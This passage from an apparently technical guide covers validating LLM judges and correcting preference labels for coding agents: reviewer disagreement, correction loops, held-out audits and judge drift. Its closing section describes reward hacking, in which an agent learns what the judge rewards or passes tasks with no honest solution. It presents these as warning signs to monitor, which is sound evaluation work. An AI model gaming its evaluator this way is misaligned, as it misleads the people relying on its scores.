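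When people barely agree, a model can pass the test without being useful. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the reviewers.

### When both verdicts are defensible

A forced choice between A and B can hide why reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers chose A on one pair because they found a bug in B, and the third missed the bug and chose B. On another pair, all three thought either patch would be fine, and two happened to choose A. Both pairs have two votes for A and one for B, but an evaluator that chose B made a mistake only on the first.

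Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in interpretation, careless mistakes, and differences in how people pick one answer when several seem reasonable. Models may pick differently from people, so an LLM judge can score badly even when people would have accepted its answers. It can also score well only because it picks the way people do when forced to choose.

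They solve this by asking each rater for a *response set*, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. If the options are win, tie and lose, a rater could mark both "win" and "tie". They tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual approach could pick a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen with their method. Toxicity depends more on interpretation than a bug does, so the effect may be smaller for code.

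A team can get most of this information by adding one question to the review form: "Would you also defend the other verdict?" If all three reviewers answer yes, the pair shouldn't count against the evaluator. It is probably a tie, so it shouldn't be in the training data either.

### When an expert prefers the minority view

Reviewers can be wrong even when they all agree. The best direct test of this comes from research on educational messages, not software. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five models labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI tool. They could give each message several of 72 topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two people's labels averaged 0.52, compared with 0.30 between a person's and a model's.

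By the usual standard, the models did worse than the human reviewers. But when an independent expert compared sets of labels without knowing who had produced them, the expert preferred the human set in 51.5% of the decided human–model comparisons and the model's set in 48.5%, which was not a significant difference. Results varied widely between models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labels to the human ones in 59% of comparisons, but Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 37%.

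For some topics, the expert sided with the models even though the people agreed with one another fairly well. When only one of two sets of labels included English language skills, the expert endorsed that label 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% if a person had. The people seem to have shared a habit of using this label too rarely. But there was only one expert, and another might have sided with the people.

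A team can run the same kind of check on the 35 pairs where the evaluator contradicts the majority. A senior developer who took no part in the first review sees the evidence for A and for B, without knowing which one the evaluator preferred or how many reviewers supported each. The 14 pairs where the evaluator contradicts all three reviewers are especially useful, because the developer may find a reproducible bug that all three missed. In that case the evaluator was right, even though the pair lowers its score on every agreement measure.

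### Keeping, softening or dropping contested pairs

The 60 split pairs could be hard, or ordinary pairs where one reviewer made a mistake. Three reviewers who are each right 89% of the time and make independent mistakes would also split on 30% of pairs. In that case the majority would be right on 89% of the split pairs, and the team could safely keep its labels.

The evaluator matches 90% of unanimous verdicts. If reviewers split only because of random slips, it should match the majority on about 49 of the 60 split pairs. It matches only 39, so at least some of these pairs are probably harder or more ambiguous than the rest.

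The strongest argument for keeping disputed pairs is that dropping them changes what the agent learns. Reviewers will probably disagree more about scope and maintainability than about correctness, so dropping every disputed pair would remove many of the pairs from which the agent learns to leave out unnecessary changes.

Softening the label keeps the pair but weakens its effect. The team can do this with conservative DPO, using the share of reviewers who voted against the labelled winner as that pair's flip rate. With a two-to-one vote, the push towards the winner at the start of training is 0.17 instead of 0.5, and it stops when the lead reaches about 0.7 points. But three votes give a poor estimate of the flip rate. If the dissenting reviewer missed a bug, softening weakens a correct label that should have kept its full weight.

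Dropping is the better choice for vague issues and ties. The experiments by Yeh and Li on chat data, in which removing suspect pairs worked much better than reversing their labels, point the same way. The team can decide by the cause of the disagreement:

| Cause | Training data | Measuring the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| One side has reproducible evidence | Keep, with the label the evidence supports | Count as a normal pair |
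| The standard is unclear but a new rule can settle it | Add the rule and review again | Use the new verdicts |
| Reviewers apply the standard correctly and still differ | Soften the label, or drop the pair if both verdicts are defensible | Report in a separate contested group |
| Two teams follow different conventions | Keep separate labels for each team's projects | Test against each team separately |

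Separate tests can matter because an evaluator that passes overall may still fail for some groups of annotators. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test by Omar and colleagues with all annotators pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

These 60 pairs are a tiny part of the training data, however the team treats them. If 30% of all 10,000 pairs would split three reviewers, about 3,000 are contested, and the team cannot identify most of them because at most one person has read each pair. But it can use the reviewers' notes on the 60 to find which criterion caused the disagreement. If most of the disputes are about how many comments to write, the team should either add a rule about comments to the standard or remove every pair in the dataset whose patches differ only in their comments.

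## Using overturned labels to correct the evaluator

After reviewing 1,600 escalated pairs and auditing another 400, the team in the running example has about 515 confirmed overturned labels. (All the example's figures are illustrative.) Correcting them still leaves about 685 wrong labels in the dataset, and the evaluator would make the same mistakes on the next batch. To prevent that, the team has to find out why the labels were wrong and change the test, prompt or rule responsible.

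### Grouping overturned labels by cause

Reviewers have already recorded the deciding criterion and their evidence for each pair, so most of the sorting consists of reading their notes.

| Cause | Correction | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| A test misses required behaviour | Add a test for it | All 8 attempts at the issue |
| A test demands something the issue doesn't ask for | Loosen or remove the test | All 8 attempts at the issue |
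| The judge lacked evidence, such as the program's output | Add the evidence to the prompt | The judge, on all similar pairs |
| The judge weighs qualities differently from the standard | Change the rubric or add examples | The judge, on all same-outcome pairs |
| The standard is unclear | Add a rule | The reviews that depend on it |
| No visible pattern | Correct only that label | Nothing |

A corrected test can fix several of an issue's labels at once. When the evaluator runs again, it should not change labels that reviewers have already settled.

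About 490 of the 515 overturned labels come from escalated pairs, so causes that trigger escalation will look more common than they are. The 25 from the audit deserve a closer look because no signal had flagged those pairs.

Disagreements among judges show where a rubric is ambiguous, but a team still needs human labels to learn which reading people intended. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of rubrics on which five judges disagreed, without using human labels. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.07, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to count as an effect under rules set in advance.

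### Skywork-Reward-V2: eight rounds of correction

The fullest published correction loop is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which used human labels to clean a collection of 40 million public preference pairs. It kept a *gold* set of pairs that people had verified and a *silver* set that language models had labelled. Each of its eight rounds had the same steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
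2. For each gold pair, search the unverified data for similar pairs, taking more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. Add the new model labels to the silver set and new human labels to the gold set.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 2 depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the correct winner:

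$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair adds eight new pairs if the reward model gets it wrong, four if the model is right with 60% confidence, and one if it is right with 90% confidence.

The search compares the conversations and a description of what a good answer needs, but not the answers themselves, so it finds similar tasks. This helps if the reward model is weak at one type of task, such as database questions. But a preference for long patches could appear in any task, so a coding team would probably also need to search by features of the answers, such as the difference in length.

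These rounds covered fewer than a million pairs. The developers used automatic filters for the remaining tens of millions. One filter kept a pair if the best reward model from the eight rounds agreed with its label, and sent the rest to the language models. The other kept a label if a separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, agreed with it and either the best reward model or the language models did too. The filters left 26 million pairs for training.

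### What the human labels added

The developers repeated the eight rounds with models alone to test whether people were necessary. The table shows the average benchmark score of the resulting reward models. The "flipped" rows are for reward models also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
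| Filtered by models alone, plus flipped pairs | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human labels | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human labels, plus flipped pairs | 83.0 |

Flipping helped much more when human labels had guided the filtering. In a later check of the automatic filters, people agreed with 92% of the flips, compared with 60% when two older reward models had made the decisions. This may explain why flipping did so badly for Yeh and Li, whose reward models had no such guidance. Flipping can work, but a team should first have people check a sample of the flips.

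A smaller experiment covered only the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and adding similar gold pairs to their prompts raised it by another 0.9. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

The annotators' instructions also mattered. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels made with a description of what to look for raised it to 72.1, and those made with the full protocol raised it to 74.2. Each group of labels covered different pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from the barest instructions may be noise.

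The full protocol let annotators use search engines and language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves. They could check code by having a model run it, and for many objective questions a model had judged each answer before they started. The experiment therefore measures the value of people working with models, and some of the gain may come from the models. The protocol also differs from the blind review recommended above.

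Only about a third of the data concerns coding, and it consists of chat answers rather than agent runs. Annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, about 100,000 in total. At an hour per pair, that many labels would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. A coding team can use the same loop, but with far fewer human labels.

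### CriterAlign: guidance from a judge's disagreements with people

In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) corrected a code judge by changing its prompt, without retraining it. They used the BigCodeReward benchmark, which Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built from 4,731 human votes for *BigCodeArena*. Voters asked two anonymous models for a program, ran both results and chose the better one. Judges must predict whether the vote was for A, B or a tie.

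Many of the judges' errors on this benchmark came from missing evidence. Zhuo and colleagues found that 13 of 15 models predicted votes better when they saw screenshots or other output from the programs. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, improved from 56.7% to 62.3%. The other two, both from the InternVL3 family, got worse by 8 to 11 points, so a team should test even a change that seems sure to help on its own judge.

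In CriterAlign, the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which already saw the programs' output. Li and colleagues set aside 946 pairs, a fifth of the data, for working out the guidance:

1. The judge compares each of these pairs and explains its choice.
2. Another model, which is given the human vote, writes a likely reason for it.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads all the records and summarises what people care about that the judge misses, overrates or underrates. It writes general guidance and separate guidance for six kinds of task.
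4. The guidance goes into the judge's prompt for all other pairs.

The full system also breaks each decision into criteria written for the task. It compares the two answers on every criterion, splits tied criteria into finer ones, and drops criteria whose verdict changes when the answers swap places. It then weighs the remaining criteria in a final call. The table gives accuracy on the 3,785 held-out pairs, where always answering A would score 45%.

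| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 60.4% |
| Single prompt with guidance | 64.4% |
| Criteria, scoring each answer separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, comparing the answers directly | 61.8% |
| The same, with finer criteria for ties | 62.2% |
| Full system with guidance | 66.3% |

Adding guidance to a single prompt gives 4.0 of the 5.9 points, so a team can try that before building the rest. Dropping criteria with unstable verdicts added about one point when Li and colleagues introduced it. It removed a third of all verdicts on single criteria and ended a clear preference for the first answer. The guidance also raised the single prompt's score on a web development benchmark from 65.0% to 67.7%.

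Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the gain from finer criteria could be noise. Li and colleagues also compared their versions on the same 3,785 pairs. If those results influenced the final design, 66.3% is slightly too high. Because the benchmark records one vote per pair, it is unclear how often a second person would have agreed, or how much of the remaining third is due to judge error.

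A person should read such guidance before using it. CriterAlign's guidance for diagrams includes a check for smooth animations, which seems to have been copied from the guidance for games. Its general guidance ranks visual design above code structure, which may match these voters' preferences but would contradict a standard for bug fixes. A coding team can also skip step 2, because its reviewers have recorded their actual reasons.

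### Keeping correction pairs out of the audit

The overturned pairs alone can't show whether a correction worked, because the old evaluator got every one of them wrong and a new one can't do worse. Suppose two new prompts each fix 60% of the 1,200 wrong labels in the original dataset and look equally good on the overturned pairs. If the first also breaks 5% of the 8,800 correct labels, the error rate still falls from 12% to 9.2%, but if the second breaks 10%, the error rate rises to 13.6%.

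Correcting an evaluator can make it worse at some judgments. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five annotated examples per criterion to the prompts of four small judges. Three of them then agreed with people more often, by 5 to 12 points. The fourth gained 44 points on one criterion but lost 30 on another, so it didn't improve overall. The test had only 44 cases. In *JET* (2026), a revised judge scored partly completed tasks better than the original did, but scored complete failures worse.

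A prompt can also overfit the pairs used to write it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If each directory counts once, the prompt matched human labels on 16 of the 39 directories not used for tuning, or 41%.

The team therefore needs separate pairs for finding corrections, choosing between versions of the evaluator, and measuring the chosen version. Testing ten equally good prompts on the same 450 pairs and keeping the best scorer can make that prompt look about 2 points better than it is. The team can reuse old blind verdicts to choose between versions, because a reviewer who chose A without seeing the evaluator's choice would still choose A if the evaluator changed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* kept an additional human-labelled set for checking progress and didn't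 use the results to steer the loop.

Which pairs to audit depends on the question:

- **How many labels in this dataset are still wrong?** The team draws a fresh random sample from the pairs nobody has reviewed, including those from issues whose tests it corrected.
- **How well will the evaluator do on new issues?** The team needs issues that played no part in the corrections. It can set some aside at the start or use the next batch. Holding back single pairs isn't enough, because a corrected test improves every pair from its issue.

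A team can use pairs chosen for being suspicious to help measure how often an evaluator agrees with a person, if it also samples the other pairs and weights each group by its real frequency. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a person labelled all 252 answers on which two judges disagreed and 252 of those on which they agreed. One judge matched the person 91.4% of the time with these weights, but the figure would have been about 77% without them.

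Pairs from a finished audit can help with the next round of corrections. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that does this every week. People label a new sample, and the developers use it to compare the judge with individual raters before adding it to the tuning data.

### When to audit again

*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* when an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases it evaluates have changed. A team should repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge model or prompt, trains a new version of the agent, or adds a new kind of task.

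An *anchor set* helps separate a change in the judge from a change in the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes it as a fixed set of items with human labels that the team never uses for tuning. Because the items stay the same, the judge must have changed if its verdicts on them shift by more than their usual random variation. This also catches updates that the model's provider doesn't announce. But old anchors contain no attempts by the new agent, so they can't replace a fresh audit.

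The hardest change to notice is an agent learning what the judge rewards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent's score rose because its wording had moved closer to what the judge looked for, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports a judge's score that stayed high while the code got worse, which a cheap syntax check would have revealed. The team can watch for these signs:

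| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The judge's scores rise but results on unseen tests don't | The agent has learned what the judge rewards |
| Winning patches get longer with each version of the agent | Training is reinforcing a preference for length |
| Reviewers overturn more of the unescalated labels | The evaluator is making mistakes that no signal catches |
| Verdicts on the anchor set shift | The judge model or its prompt has changed |
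| The agent passes a task that has no honest solution | The agent has found a way around the check |
| Reviewers keep citing a reason missing from the standard | The tasks have changed and the standard needs a new rule |

A fixed alarm threshold for the share of overturned labels works only on randomly chosen pairs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests a formal review when people override more than 15% of a judge's verdicts. In the running example, reviewers correctly overturn about 31% of escalated labels, so applying that rule to them would raise an alarm even when escalation is working well.

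During a long training run, the team can spread the audit over time. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) checked its judge on 10 attempts from each of 10 points in training. Ten attempts are too few to measure the judge's accuracy at any one point, but comparing the first half of the run with the second could reveal a large decline. If it does, the team should stop training on the newest labels, return to the last version of the agent that passed an audit, and look for the cause among the latest overturned pairs.
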